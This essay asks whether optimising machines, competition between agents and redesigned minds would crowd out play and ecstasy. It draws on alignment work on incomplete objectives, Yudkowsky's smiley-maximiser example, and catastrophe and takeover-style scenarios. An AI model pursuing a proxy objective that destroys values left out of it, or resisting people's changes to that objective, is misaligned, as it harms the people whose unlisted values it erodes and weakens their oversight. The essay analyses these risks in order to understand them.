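Zero play means that the town spends nothing on play. Negative play means using up what earlier generations left, such as knocking down the dance hall for its bricks. The step from −0.9 to −0.99 gains the optimiser about 0.01 points and costs the town about 2.3. As play approaches −1, true value falls without limit, though the score never gets above 4.03. (The example isn't strictly an instance of the theorem, which needs a value function that works for every number, and a logarithm doesn't.)

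The town could not detect this problem from the score. Suppose the town had started with 1 unit of work, 1 of health and 10 of play. As the optimiser moved resources out of play, true value would at first rise from 3.78 to 4.83, and the town would be pleased. The optimiser would then continue until there were 6 units of work, 6 of health and none of play. The score would keep rising even as true value fell. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in a simulated system that recommends content to users, where overall value rises at first and later falls, whichever two of the four attributes the score counts.

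### Where the assumptions are weak

The theorem assumes that play always detracts from the objective, but some play contributes to it. If a game of football at lunch makes people healthier, an optimiser that counts health will keep the football. It will keep only as much as health requires, though, so pointless play, which Sirius mostly cared about, is still unprotected.

Even useful things are safe only if the optimiser knows that they are useful. The German foresters didn't know that leaf litter and varied plants had been keeping the soil healthy. The damage took several generations to show, but their forests became more vulnerable to disease and storms and eventually began to die. People then had to add fertiliser and bring back birds and insects artificially.

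The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes its objective fully, but most real planners stop earlier because they run out of money or get sued. If a planning office that counts only work and health moves the town from 4, 4, 4 to 4.5, 4.5, 3, the town loses 0.03 of its 4.83, and probably nobody notices. So an incomplete objective can be nearly harmless when an engineer has weak tools and disastrous when the same engineer has powerful ones, which is a reason to take Sirius's worry more seriously for a superintelligence than for a city council.

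Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a designer would need far too much information to write a more complete objective. They consider fixed objectives based on outcomes, whether written by a programmer or learned from human ratings. A robot that acts at random falls over and lies there, but a highly capable robot with a random objective does much worse because it rearranges the world to suit that objective. They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between these two.

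They then prove that an objective must contain a minimum amount of information to avoid catastrophe. This minimum grows as safe outcomes get rarer. It also grows as each outcome gets harder to attain, because the designer needs a longer list of safe alternatives in case the first ones turn out to be impossible. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

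This conclusion depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In the simplest version of the model, if one outcome in a hundred is safe, the designer wants a safe result half the time, and any given outcome is attainable one time in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical phone photo. The minimum becomes impractically large if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, or if any given outcome is far harder to attain than one time in a million. Both may well be true, since most ways of arranging a city's atoms aren't cities, and nobody could bring about one exact arrangement on demand. But this version assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. People's values have more pattern than that. For example, someone who knows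 that Anna enjoyed dancing on Friday can make a decent guess about whether she would enjoy a concert on Saturday. So the result is a good reason to distrust a short list of values, but a weaker reason to think that no machine could learn enough about what people value.

### When people adopt the score themselves

People can also do this to themselves, with no optimiser in charge. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends had Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps, and they cancelled dinners because they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put steps first.

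Nguyen calls this value capture. It starts when somebody whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, enters a setting that offers "a simplified, typically quantified version" of them, as he put it in an interview quoted by Daily Nous (2026). The simplified version then takes over. According to *Value Capture*, people are vulnerable because crisp values have an advantage in both private reasoning and public justification. Anybody can check a reason like "I need 2,000 more steps," unlike "I felt like hearing some Verdi." Nguyen excludes people who use a metric as a tool and keep checking it against what they care about, so a runner who takes off the watch when it stops helping isn't captured.

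Value capture differs from Goodhart's law because it changes what people value. In the town, true value included play all along, so people had lost something and could in principle complain. A captured person no longer values play, so by their own standards 6, 6, 0 is now better than 4, 4, 4, and they would report being satisfied in a survey. Their condition is close to that of Nietzsche's last man, who has to ask what a star is but believes he is happy.

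The holiday story is weak evidence, because John and Shelley may just like walking or may have wanted to avoid the opera. Nguyen's own case is better evidence, because he can report what he lost. 99% Invisible's *The Score* retells the story, which opens his 2026 book of the same name. Nobody told him to care about philosophy rankings, but everybody around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing them. He got so bored with his writing that he nearly quit the profession. Then he ignored the metrics and followed his curiosity. His story suggests that capture can be reversible, at least for somebody who remembers what he used to enjoy.

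Institutions may find it harder to escape. In his newsletter The Ruffian, Leslie describes a study, cited by Nguyen, in which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder examined a ranking of American law schools. The schools had developed in different directions over a century, and the ranking destroyed that diversity by leading them all to chase the same measures.

According to Publishers Weekly's summary of Nguyen's book *The Score*, scoring in games and sports gives players conditions in which they can be creative, while scoring in institutions tends to make policies rigid and distort values. One likely reason is that climbers can forget about difficulty grades when they go home, while a law school's ranking continues to affect it. If so, the danger depends less on whether a score exists than on whether people can set it aside.

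### The rationalists had the same fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation that became MIRI and of the forum Less Wrong, made a version of Sirius's complaint in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He argued that a future can lose nearly all its worth if the minds that shape it lack even one part of human value. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time.

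Heylighen reports another of Yudkowsky's examples, from 2011. Bill Hibbard had proposed building superintelligence to maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky asked how the machine would check its success. If it counted smiling faces, the easiest solution would be to fill the universe with tiny smileys. Hibbard and others objected that no superintelligence would make such a stupid mistake. But the machine wouldn't need to be mistaken. Like the foresters, who knew what a bird was, it could know what happiness is and still produce smileys if its objective counted smileys.

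So the people behind the Singularity Summit had thought about what code leaves out, and Yudkowsky had probably thought about it more than Sirius had. Sirius wanted to keep some parts of life out of the engineers' reach. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to reach everything anyway, so he wanted engineers to get the objective right.

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), Yudkowsky suggested that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. This deals with the omission problem in principle, because anything people would want on reflection counts, even if no programmer thought to list it.

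It is less clear how non-rational experience would do under this procedure. Many people wish they were more disciplined. Someone dancing at two in the morning may wish to be the kind of person who goes to bed at eleven, and a machine that faithfully extrapolated this wish would end the dancing. People who knew more and thought faster might also lose their taste for jokes that depend on being fooled. But they might instead conclude, as many thoughtful people already have, that a life without any foolishness is a bad one. The requirement of agreement also protects non-rational experience more than it may seem to. Many people are glad that Salvador Dalí existed, though few would want to be him, and nearly everyone wants some freedom to be left alone. The proposal leaves how to weigh these considerations to a calculation that nobody knows how to carry out.

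### Remedies for an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the robot to change anything its score leaves out. In the town, this would fix play at 4, so the robot could raise its score only by dividing the other 8 units better, which would also raise true value. But the robot would have to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed, and play would be stuck at whatever level it happened to have.

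Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting the human change the score as the world changes. At 6, 6, 0, a small increase in play is worth seven times as much as the same increase in work, so the next score should count play. They prove that repeated updates converge on the best outcome if each new score counts only the attributes for which a small increase currently adds the most and the least value, and the robot leaves the other attributes unchanged. In the town, trading work for play in the first round gives 3, 6, 3, with a true value of 4.72. Trading health for play in the second round gives 3, 4.5, 4.5 and raises the true value to 4.80.

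This works only if people notice that they miss play, the robot acts slowly enough for them to react, and it doesn't stop them from changing the score. Value capture undermines the first condition, because people who have come to share the robot's score won't ask for a different one.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends building machines that are uncertain about what people want and that keep learning it from them. Suppose the town's optimiser assigns a 50% probability to play counting. It then maximises ln(1+w) + ln(1+h) + 0.5 ln(1+p) and chooses w = 5, h = 5 and p = 2, for a true value of 4.68, which is nearly as high as if it were certain that play counts. But if it assigns only a 1% probability, it runs play down to about −0.93 and true value falls to 1.42. If play isn't among the possibilities it considers, its uncertainty about other things doesn't help. Uncertainty protects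 a value roughly to the extent that the designer or the data led the machine to give that value weight.

Another option is to limit how hard the machine optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however little information people can supply about their values, some objective improves on the starting point, provided the optimiser stays close enough to that point. This fits the planning office that did only 0.03 of damage. However, the theorem doesn't specify where to stop. A limited machine also does less good, so people who want it to cure cancer will be tempted to raise the limit.

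Machines can also learn values from what people write and choose, as language models already do to some extent. This is probably the best way to avoid leaving out a value by accident, since people write a great deal about things like dancing. But what people write and choose also reflects their captured values. A system that inferred John and Shelley's values from what they did on holiday would conclude that they wanted to increase their step counts.

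### The objection to optimising at all

All these remedies treat the objective as the problem, or at least the combination of a bad objective and a strong optimiser. Schmer-Galunder thinks optimisation is itself part of the problem, because even well-specified values become distorted once a system optimises for them. She gives three reasons, some better than others.

Schmer-Galunder first appeals to Goodhart's law, arguing that an optimiser takes the most efficient path to its target, which rarely preserves what the value was about. This is right about proxies, but it doesn't support the stronger claim about perfectly specified values, which aren't proxies. She admits in a footnote that her argument somewhat conflates values with their proxies.

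Her second reason is that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas many values have a right amount. Courage, in Aristotle's account, isn't the maximum of risk-taking. A mathematician could reply that an objective can peak anywhere, so a designer could give the highest score to moderate risk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do assume in their model that more is always better, but optimisation doesn't require this. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby, whom Heylighen cites, thought of achieving a goal as keeping many variables within desirable limits, which allows for a right amount of each. Her criticism is therefore a good one against crude objectives, but it doesn't apply to careful ones.

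The third reason is that values have to stay open to change, and a civilisation that has optimised for one idea of flourishing has already decided what being human means. Schmer-Galunder draws here on Nguyen's point that a metric may capture what a value is now but stops it from developing. In 1950, nobody could have put funk into an objective, because James Brown hadn't invented it yet. Even if an objective had described the musical tastes of 1950 perfectly, a system built to serve it would have given no weight to the rehearsal rooms, cheap clubs and wasted evenings that funk came out of.

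Updating the objective would only partly solve this problem, because the updates would have to come from people who grew up under the old one. If the old objective had already crowded out the settings where new tastes develop, people would have fewer new tastes to report, and the system would record this as success. Designers could add novelty itself to the objective, but they would need a way to measure it, and by Goodhart's law that measure would become less reliable once the system optimized for it.

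In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, share some of this unease. They want AI to actively support human flourishing, but they warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, and say that users and communities should decide which goals a system pursues for them. Even so, the paper also refers to "maximizing human flourishing". Giving people control over the goals helps with paternalism, but it does little for people whose goals a metric has already captured.

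More crudely, the town could reserve four of its twelve units, bar the optimiser from using them, and let people use them however they like. Nobody would have to define play, measure it or predict what it will turn into. If people spent the four units on play and the optimiser divided the other eight equally, true value would again be 4.83. But somebody would have to choose the size of the reserve without knowing what it is for, and then defend it, because the optimiser could raise its score from 3.22 to 3.89 by taking those units.

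## How competition removes what does not pay

Suppose the town keeps its reserve of four units for play, and no optimiser ever takes it. A neighbouring town puts everything into work. It grows slightly faster, and after a few generations it can buy the first town's land. Dancing can become rare this way even if nobody in either town dislikes it. Like the story of the last man, this example leads to Sirius's conclusion without his premises, and it requires only competition between the towns.

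In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argues that we can't trust evolution to keep leading somewhere good just because it got us from microbes to minds. He says that past progress may have been luck, and that even if it wasn't, the conditions that once favoured creatures who joke and dance may not last.

In the scenario he calls All-Work-And-No-Fun, everybody is still conscious, but humour, games, art, sex, dancing and friendship have become rare or disappeared, because the fittest way to live is drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". In a darker scenario, uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers, save effort by hiring specialised modules to do their arithmetic, then to talk for them, and finally to make decisions about their lives. More efficient rivals outcompete any upload that prefers to do these things itself. Eventually,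 nobody conscious may be left.

Bostrom calls agents who keep consciousness and pursue activities for their own sake "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. He claims only that we have no strong reason to assume they won't lose.

### Half a percentage point

Suppose one group of a thousand agents puts all its spare income into growth and grows by 10% a year, while another group of the same size spends a little on parties and grows by 9.5%. The second group's share of the total after t years is 1.095^t / (1.095^t + 1.10^t).

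| Years | Party-goers' share | Their number if resources are unlimited | Their number if the total can't exceed 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 39% | 8.7 million | 776 |
| 500 | 9% | 5 × 10^22 | 186 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 2.6 × 10^42 | 21 |

With unlimited resources, the party-goers end up with 1% of the total, but there are more of them every year and nobody has taken anything from them. Enormous numbers of them will still dance to James Brown. Bostrom would call this a disaster anyway, because the growers use up matter and sunlight that could have gone to something more meaningful. People can worry about the future of dancing without sharing his judgement about what the universe ought to contain.

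But resources can't stay unlimited. By year 1,000, there would be over 400 trillion party-goers for every gram of the Earth. Moving into space wouldn't help for long. Bostrom notes that even expansion at the speed of light would add resources only in proportion to the square of time, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. Thomas Malthus made this argument in 1798, setting exponential population growth against linear growth in resources. As *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) points out, his conclusion follows from his premises, given enough time.

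The last column assumes there is room for only 2,000 agents, and both groups shrink by the same proportion each year to fit. This limit doesn't affect each group's share, but a falling share now means a falling number. A difference of half a percentage point is enough to eliminate the last party-goer after about 1,670 years.

### What else has to be true

A fixed limit isn't enough on its own. If a court gave each group half the resources and enforced this forever, the party-goers would keep their thousand places and the growers would crowd only each other. For the party-goers to disappear, all of these have to hold:

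1. Some agents give up play in order to grow, and this really makes them grow faster.
2. They pass this trait on reliably.
3. Resources run short.
4. Nothing stops the growers from taking what the others hold.

People today mostly don't meet the second condition, and they barely try to meet the first. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm as often as he could, and few men do. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a widely read essay by a psychiatrist and blogger, discusses Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as they can. The movement calculated that if it began with 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, it would be a majority within three generations. But according to its own literature, about 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate, the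 movement would shrink by a fifth each generation even with eight children per couple.

Uploads would remove this protection. A copy of a hard-working mind doesn't need eighteen years of care, and it starts with exactly the original's values. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days. Keeping the growers from appearing would also be hard, since some people alive now would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

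On the fourth condition, Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold forever against much richer neighbours, who could stage a coup or lobby for favourable laws. Property rights also don't cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as most of space. He also thinks the party-goers might fail to protect themselves even if they all wanted to. A million people may each want there to be dancers in the distant future, but spend their money on something else because each knows their own contribution would make almost no difference.

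These are reasons to think the fourth condition could hold, but they don't show that it will. Plenty of small countries have survived next to larger and richer ones. But the argument covers a very long time, and the protection has to work throughout.

### The dream time

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people in rich countries live in an unusual period, which he calls the dream time. In *Dreamtime Drift*, he revisits the argument he made when he introduced the idea fifteen years earlier. Our ancestors lived close to subsistence and our distant descendants will too, he argued, so both have to behave in ways that help them survive. We have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes", so we can live long and happily with false beliefs and values that do nothing for our survival. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes him calling ours the most "deluded and unadaptive"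 era of all.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world run by "ems", his word for uploads. Employers can copy any good worker, so wages fall close to subsistence, but Hanson doesn't conclude that this would end pointless fun. The world economy may double every few weeks. If it doubled every three weeks and the party-goers fell behind by the same amount per doubling, the first 100 years in the table above would take less than ten months, and the full 1,000 about eight years.

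Even so, Hanson expects ems to play. In *Play Will Persist*, he points out that foragers and farmers also lived in competitive societies near subsistence, and their lives were full of music, teasing, stories and sports. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, says he thinks ems would also keep love, friendship, sex, ritual and religion. It reports that he expects em society to be more conformist than ours, since most of an em's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of long-established clans. So even on Hanson's hopeful account, a James Brown would have better prospects than a Salvador Dalí, because a team of near-copies could enjoy a party but might not tolerate a member who makes no sense.

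The history is good evidence that poverty alone doesn't destroy play. It is weaker evidence about the ems, because foragers and farmers competed only against other humans, who also liked music, and nobody could replace them with workers who didn't. Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson's whole analysis tacitly assumes ems are as human as we are. That assumption is fair for the first ems, which are copies of people. But if somebody later finds a way to remove the taste for music, and the altered ems get slightly more done, the farmers' village dances are no longer much evidence about ems.

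### Traps that everybody hates and rivals who don't mind

Alexander named his essay after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice, whom the poet Allen Ginsberg made into a symbol of modern civilisation. The essay is about what Alexander calls multipolar traps. When people compete for one thing, somebody finds a way to gain an advantage by giving up something else they value. Everybody else has to do the same or lose. Soon nobody has an advantage, and they have all lost the thing they gave up.

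One of his examples is an island where rats live well and compose great works of art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them and too little food. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. No rat wanted this, and they may all miss the art.

Alexander thinks four things have held such traps back so far:

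- There have been spare resources. He compares our era to the time after a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, when the animals that find it have more food than they can eat.
- Bodies have limits. Exhausted workers get less done, so even a ruthless employer has to let them rest.
- Businesses and politicians often win by giving people what they want. A nightclub makes money because people like to dance.
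- People coordinate through laws, customs and friendships.

He expects technology to weaken the first three. A machine doesn't need to rest, for example, and the nightclub helps dancers only while they have money.

Carlsmith (2025), in the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, argues that Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. The first is a real trap, in which everybody would prefer another outcome and so has a reason to agree to stop. If the rats could make a binding agreement to limit their numbers, they could all go back to composing. Such an agreement may be very difficult to reach, but nobody would oppose it. The second problem is a rival that likes the race, which Carlsmith calls a locust. A locust wants to grow and consume as fast as it can, and has no further use for what it gains. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so an agreement to slow down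 would offer it nothing.

People who love dancing have a good way to compete with anybody but a locust. They can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, then spend the proceeds differently at the end, which is known as strategy-stealing. They don't have to do the work themselves. Carlsmith expects machines to outperform humans at almost all work, but points out that a machine could work for somebody who dances. In the example of the two groups, the party-goers could invest everything, grow at 10% like the growers, and keep their half.

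Strategy-stealing may preserve a group that values ecstasy in principle, but the group would have to go without ecstasy for as long as the race continues. After a thousand years of growth without dancing, it might no longer remember why it wanted the money. Strategy-stealing also fails against locusts, who never stop growing to spend what they have accumulated.

It is unclear how many locusts there would be, but Bostrom's argument holds even if there are few, because a small minority that grows faster ends up as the majority. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes complete selfishness, and that the outlook is much better if people are only 95% selfish. *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* describes a simple model with the opposite result, in which a single defector can set off a process that eliminates all the cooperators. Both can be right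 about different cases. A little decency helps a lot in a village where people remember who cheated them and exclude him, but it helps much less against a stranger who can make a million copies of himself and doesn't want to be included.

Carlsmith also warns against assuming that a locust world would be empty. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be intelligent. Consciousness may come with any mind that can reflect on itself. Constant competition might also produce a changing variety of strategies, as in an ecosystem. He is less hopeful that beauty would follow from usefulness, noting that missiles aren't that beautiful. He thinks we shouldn't risk such a world, because it could plausibly be very bad.

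### Whether play pays its way

All of this assumes that play slows growth. If the parties restored the half percentage point of growth they take away, the party-goers would never fall behind. The parties might do this, mainly because play helps people explore, bond, and show what they can do.

People who mess about sometimes find things that people with a plan would not. Suppose the party-goers' messing about leads, once every twenty years, to a discovery that makes them 10% richer. Over those twenty years they fall behind by about 9.5%, so one discovery roughly makes up the loss. That rate isn't absurd, but the discovery only helps them catch up if the growers can't copy it. If they can, both groups get 10% richer and the party-goers stay about 9.5% behind. Discoveries therefore protect play best where knowledge spreads slowly or players can keep it secret. Copying also weakens the related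 argument that the young need play to learn, because an upload can start life with an experienced adult's skills and its owner doesn't have to pay for a childhood.

Bonding is harder to copy. A team that has laughed together may trust each other more and spend less time checking each other's work, and a rival can't gain that trust by reading about it. But there may one day be easier ways to establish trust. Bostrom suggests that advanced agents might use mind-scanning to prove that they are permanently committed to an alliance. If that worked, strangers could trust each other completely without bonding first.

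Signalling is the explanation that Bostrom takes most seriously. A peacock's tail is so expensive that only a healthy peacock can afford one, which makes it good evidence of health. Dancing, joking and writing poetry may be partly human versions of the tail. Our ancestors did these things long before anybody was rich, so they can't just be products of the dream time. But he gives three reasons for doubt:

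- Many natural displays exist to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need mates to reproduce.
- There may be cheaper ways to prove one's qualities. Professional lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly.
- Some displays aren't worth saving. The Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest competed for status by destroying huge amounts of their own wealth, and gang violence is often a display too.

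Signalling would also protect some kinds of fun much better than others. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)*, Hanson said that art is roughly "impressive things that are hard to do" without much other purpose. When the host asked which voluntary activities have least to do with signalling, he suggested scratching your butt. A world that rewards display would therefore protect a virtuoso's solo but not somebody's bad, blissful dancing in the kitchen.

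These replies make it unlikely that competition would remove all play, at least while the competitors are anything like us. Carlsmith adds that competitiveness isn't a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. People who play may win in some niches. But competition would keep play only in the amounts and forms that help competitors win, as the optimiser kept lunchtime football for the sake of health.

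### Whether an early lead would last

If play gives no competitive advantage, people who value it could still get ahead before the growers do and then defend what they have. But a lead alone wouldn't last. Even if they started with nine times as much as the growers, the growers would catch up after about 480 years.

The outcome then depends on how many resources defence requires. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk argues that it would require few in space, where everything is far away and hard to reach quickly. Whoever arrives at a star first could defend it with a small fraction of its resources, while an attacker would need far more to take it. The commenter puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and concludes that ignoring locusts altogether would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. If defence does have the advantage, the party-goers would get no larger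 share of the universe, but they could keep the share they had.

Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that defence will win in space, and their confidence clearly surprises him. The commenter admits that the most efficient structures might be easy targets, in which case defence would take a lot of resources. A race for territory is a further difficulty, because if the best territory goes to whoever launches earliest, people who take time to dance or to think about what they want from the future are at a disadvantage.

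Bostrom points out that a society may cut back on fun even before anybody attacks, if it expects to lose otherwise. Its leaders might cancel this year's festival because a rival could become dangerous in fifty years.

### The price of ending the race

Bostrom concludes that if competition is heading this way, the only remedy is to change what it rewards. He proposes taxing the activities that threaten eudaemonic agents and subsidising the agents themselves. He prefers taxes to bans because growers can be useful to have around. In the example, if the growers handed over only 0.25% of their wealth each year, both groups would grow by 9.75% and neither would ever overtake the other.

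But a single country couldn't do this, because the tax would slow its growth and untaxed countries would overtake it. So Bostrom argues that it would take what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top and no outside rivals. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. He thinks a singleton could leave most people's lives alone. Alexander similarly hopes for a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values, because he thinks outsiders would eventually overwhelm any smaller group that tried to shield itself from competition.

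Sirius would have a strong reason to object to a singleton, because he feared a system that nobody could leave, and a singleton is one by design. Bostrom admits that a singleton could raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Carlsmith compares stopping dangerous rivals early to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Carlsmith also lists less dramatic dangers, such as stagnation, incompetence and uniformity. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

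The subsidy has its own problem, because an official has to decide who qualifies. Festivals and orchestras probably would, but Joaquin Phoenix's pretend rap career might not, and people would soon learn to have the kinds of fun that qualify. Anyone who sincerely wanted to work all the time would count as a deviant in such a world, and the singleton would have to restrain these people if there were enough of them.

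A narrower rule would only stop the growers from taking what other people already own. Officials could enforce it without defining play, and the party-goers could waste their half however they liked. But the rule wouldn't cover places that nobody owns yet, which would go to whoever gave up partying to get there first.

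## What redesigned minds would gain and lose

Transhumanists propose to redesign the human mind, whereas an optimiser or a richer neighbour can take the places where people dance but leaves their minds as they are. Several of the best-known transhumanists say this redesign would give people more ecstasy and play than anybody has now. If they are right, Sirius had it backwards, and the unimproved human brain crowds out these experiences.

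### Gradients of bliss

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, the British philosopher David Pearce (1995) proposes using genetic engineering and nanotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. He expects this to take about a thousand years. Our descendants would be guided by "gradients of bliss", the differences between one wonderful state and a slightly more wonderful one, instead of by pleasure and pain.

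Pearce thinks nothing less will work because of the hedonic treadmill, the tendency of people's mood to drift back to its usual level after good or bad luck. Lottery winners and newlyweds, for example, soon feel much as they did before. He argues that the treadmill evolved because discontent is good for our genes, so political reform can't make people lastingly happy unless somebody also changes the brain to raise that usual level. He notes that a few people's usual mood is already much higher without their being ill. He also cites tuberculosis patients who took the drug iproniazid in the early 1950s and within weeks became so cheerful that doctors described them as "dancing in the aisles". Most hadn't been depressed before. Pearce suspects the doctors exaggerated, but the drug did lead to the first antidepressants.

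Pearce promises more beautiful music, better sex and deeper mystical experience. He says many euphoric states that depend on the brain chemical dopamine make people more active and interested in more things, so Kurzweil's picture of people lying around on morphine doesn't fit Pearce's proposal. Critics usually picture a rat with an electrode in its brain, pressing a lever for pleasure until it forgets to eat. Pearce treats the human version of this as one of very many possibilities, and recommends a different one.

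The dopamine argument is weaker than it looks. Since the 1990s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have collected evidence that dopamine drives wanting more than liking. A rat that presses a lever for days may crave the reward more than it enjoys it, and a person with plenty of dopamine might rush from party to party without enjoying any of them more.

Pearce also predicts that future minds will be "incomprehensibly diverse", with happiness as the one thing they all share. But he adds that deliberately re-creating today's ordinary states of mind may one day be outlawed as cruel, a prediction he doesn't quite endorse. This is hard to reconcile with *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012), where he expects people to rewrite their own genes and moods at home and says they won't want governments controlling their state of mind through drug laws. It is therefore unclear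 whether people who wanted to experience an old-fashioned bad mood would be allowed to.

### Better ears

Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is written as a letter from the reader's possible future self. He asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, then says it is no closer to his own happiness than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the sun. He urges humans to conquer ageing, expand their minds and raise their wellbeing. The mental faculties he thinks worth expanding include music, humour, spirituality, eroticism, art and gossip. Sirius found sex and rapture missing from the 2012 summit, but Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, had asked for more of both four years earlier.

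The argument behind the letter is in Bostrom (2008), *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above what any human can now reach without new technology. The capacities he has in mind are health, emotion and cognition, and he counts the appreciation of music, humour, eroticism and spirituality as cognition. His case for wanting more of them goes roughly like this:

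1. People already try to improve these capacities, for example by learning an instrument.
2. Those who have a lot of a capacity seem at least as keen on further improvement as those who have little. Gifted musicians practise more than people with no ear.
3. People who have a capacity are better placed than others to judge what it is worth.
4. It would be a strange coincidence if further improvement stopped being worthwhile exactly at the top of the present human range.

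Bostrom says he bases the second step on anecdote and personal observation, and he admits that gifted people may have wanted the gift more to begin with. The last step is more convincing, at least for music, where a better ear lets a listener hear structure that other people miss. It is weaker for humour, since someone who can predict every punchline may laugh less.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would do, and what the point would be, if superintelligence went well and nobody's effort had any practical use. Human nature is also malleable in Bostrom's "solved world", so the utopians in Suits's *The Grasshopper*, who couldn't bear to be only playing, could have that discomfort removed.

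According to the book, people in a solved world could still have pleasure, richly textured experience and activities they do for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as players do in a game, and they would still have ties to other people and to traditions. If a friend asks Anna to sing at his wedding, for example, no machine can do it for her, because he wants Anna herself to sing.

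Play does well on this list because people enjoy it even when machines are better at it, as they still enjoy chess after Deep Blue. Being able to change what we enjoy is more of a threat than idleness. If Anna can adjust herself to enjoy anything, she could enjoy counting blades of grass as much as dancing, and she would need some reason besides enjoyment to prefer dancing.

### A loud future

The third answer is Yudkowsky's Fun Theory, which Less Wrong's page on *Fun Theory* defines as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. He was partly responding to critics of life extension, who often say that living for centuries would be boring. His *31 Laws of Fun*, from January 2009, condenses his conclusions into advice for anyone imagining a better world.

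Much of Yudkowsky's advice is against making life easy. An easier video game isn't always a better one, so a good future should clear away drudgery to make room for harder and more interesting challenges. People need novelty, and the faster they learn, the more of it they need, because they exhaust a subject sooner. Hunter-gatherers whittled their own flutes and played their own music, and Yudkowsky would like future people to do more for themselves too, with tools they understand. He would rather they live under stable rules that are the same for everyone than have more powerful minds manage their lives.

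He is also much more cautious than Pearce about altering brains. He advises looking first for ways to improve people's surroundings and, if minds must change, preferring small changes to large ones. He leaves open whether a good world would abolish pain or only make it milder and rarer, though he is sure that nobody could write a good story about a world without pain.

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be disgusted and frightened. A future that is better than ours by as much should therefore shock us too. Yudkowsky noticed that his own serious proposals would not, because he had designed them to look safe and sane, with everything voluntary and controls to keep people from disturbing their neighbours. When he instead combined every arguably good idea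 that offended him, he found the result more attractive than any of his serious proposals.

In *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky observes that utopias and dystopias both confirm the values their author started with, and he asks readers to imagine a third kind of world that is strange but arguably better. In his example, people keep science secret so that everyone can have the pleasure of discovering it, and fearsome initiation rites surround the laboratories. He leaves readers to invent the economic, sexual and political versions.

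Yudkowsky, a rationalist, wrote these essays three years before the summit Sirius attended, and he states Sirius's complaint better than Sirius does. The essays don't establish that a strange future would be good. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying bad inferences, and says only a few of the changes that would disturb us are improvements.

### Whether joy needs a low

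A common objection is that people can't value highs without lows. The strongest version is that someone who had never been unhappy wouldn't know what happiness was. Pearce answers with the example of a rat that presses a lever to stimulate its brain through an electrode. The rat shows no sign of needing to suffer in order to enjoy the stimulation. If it only craves the stimulation and doesn't enjoy it, though, the example does little to answer the objection.

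His better answer separates how good people feel from how well their feelings guide them. According to BLTC's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), a talk on a website that promotes Pearce's programme, a creature can respond sensibly to the world as long as it feels a difference between "wonderful" and "not-quite-as-wonderful". Suppose Anna rates three days on a scale from −10 to 10, and an engineer then either compresses her moods into the top of the old scale or raises them all by the same amount.

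| Day | Anna now | Squeezed (8.5 + 0.15 × old rating) | Lifted (old rating + 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funeral | −8 | 7.3 | 12 |
| An ordinary Tuesday | 0 | 8.5 | 20 |
| A very good party | 6 | 9.4 | 26 |

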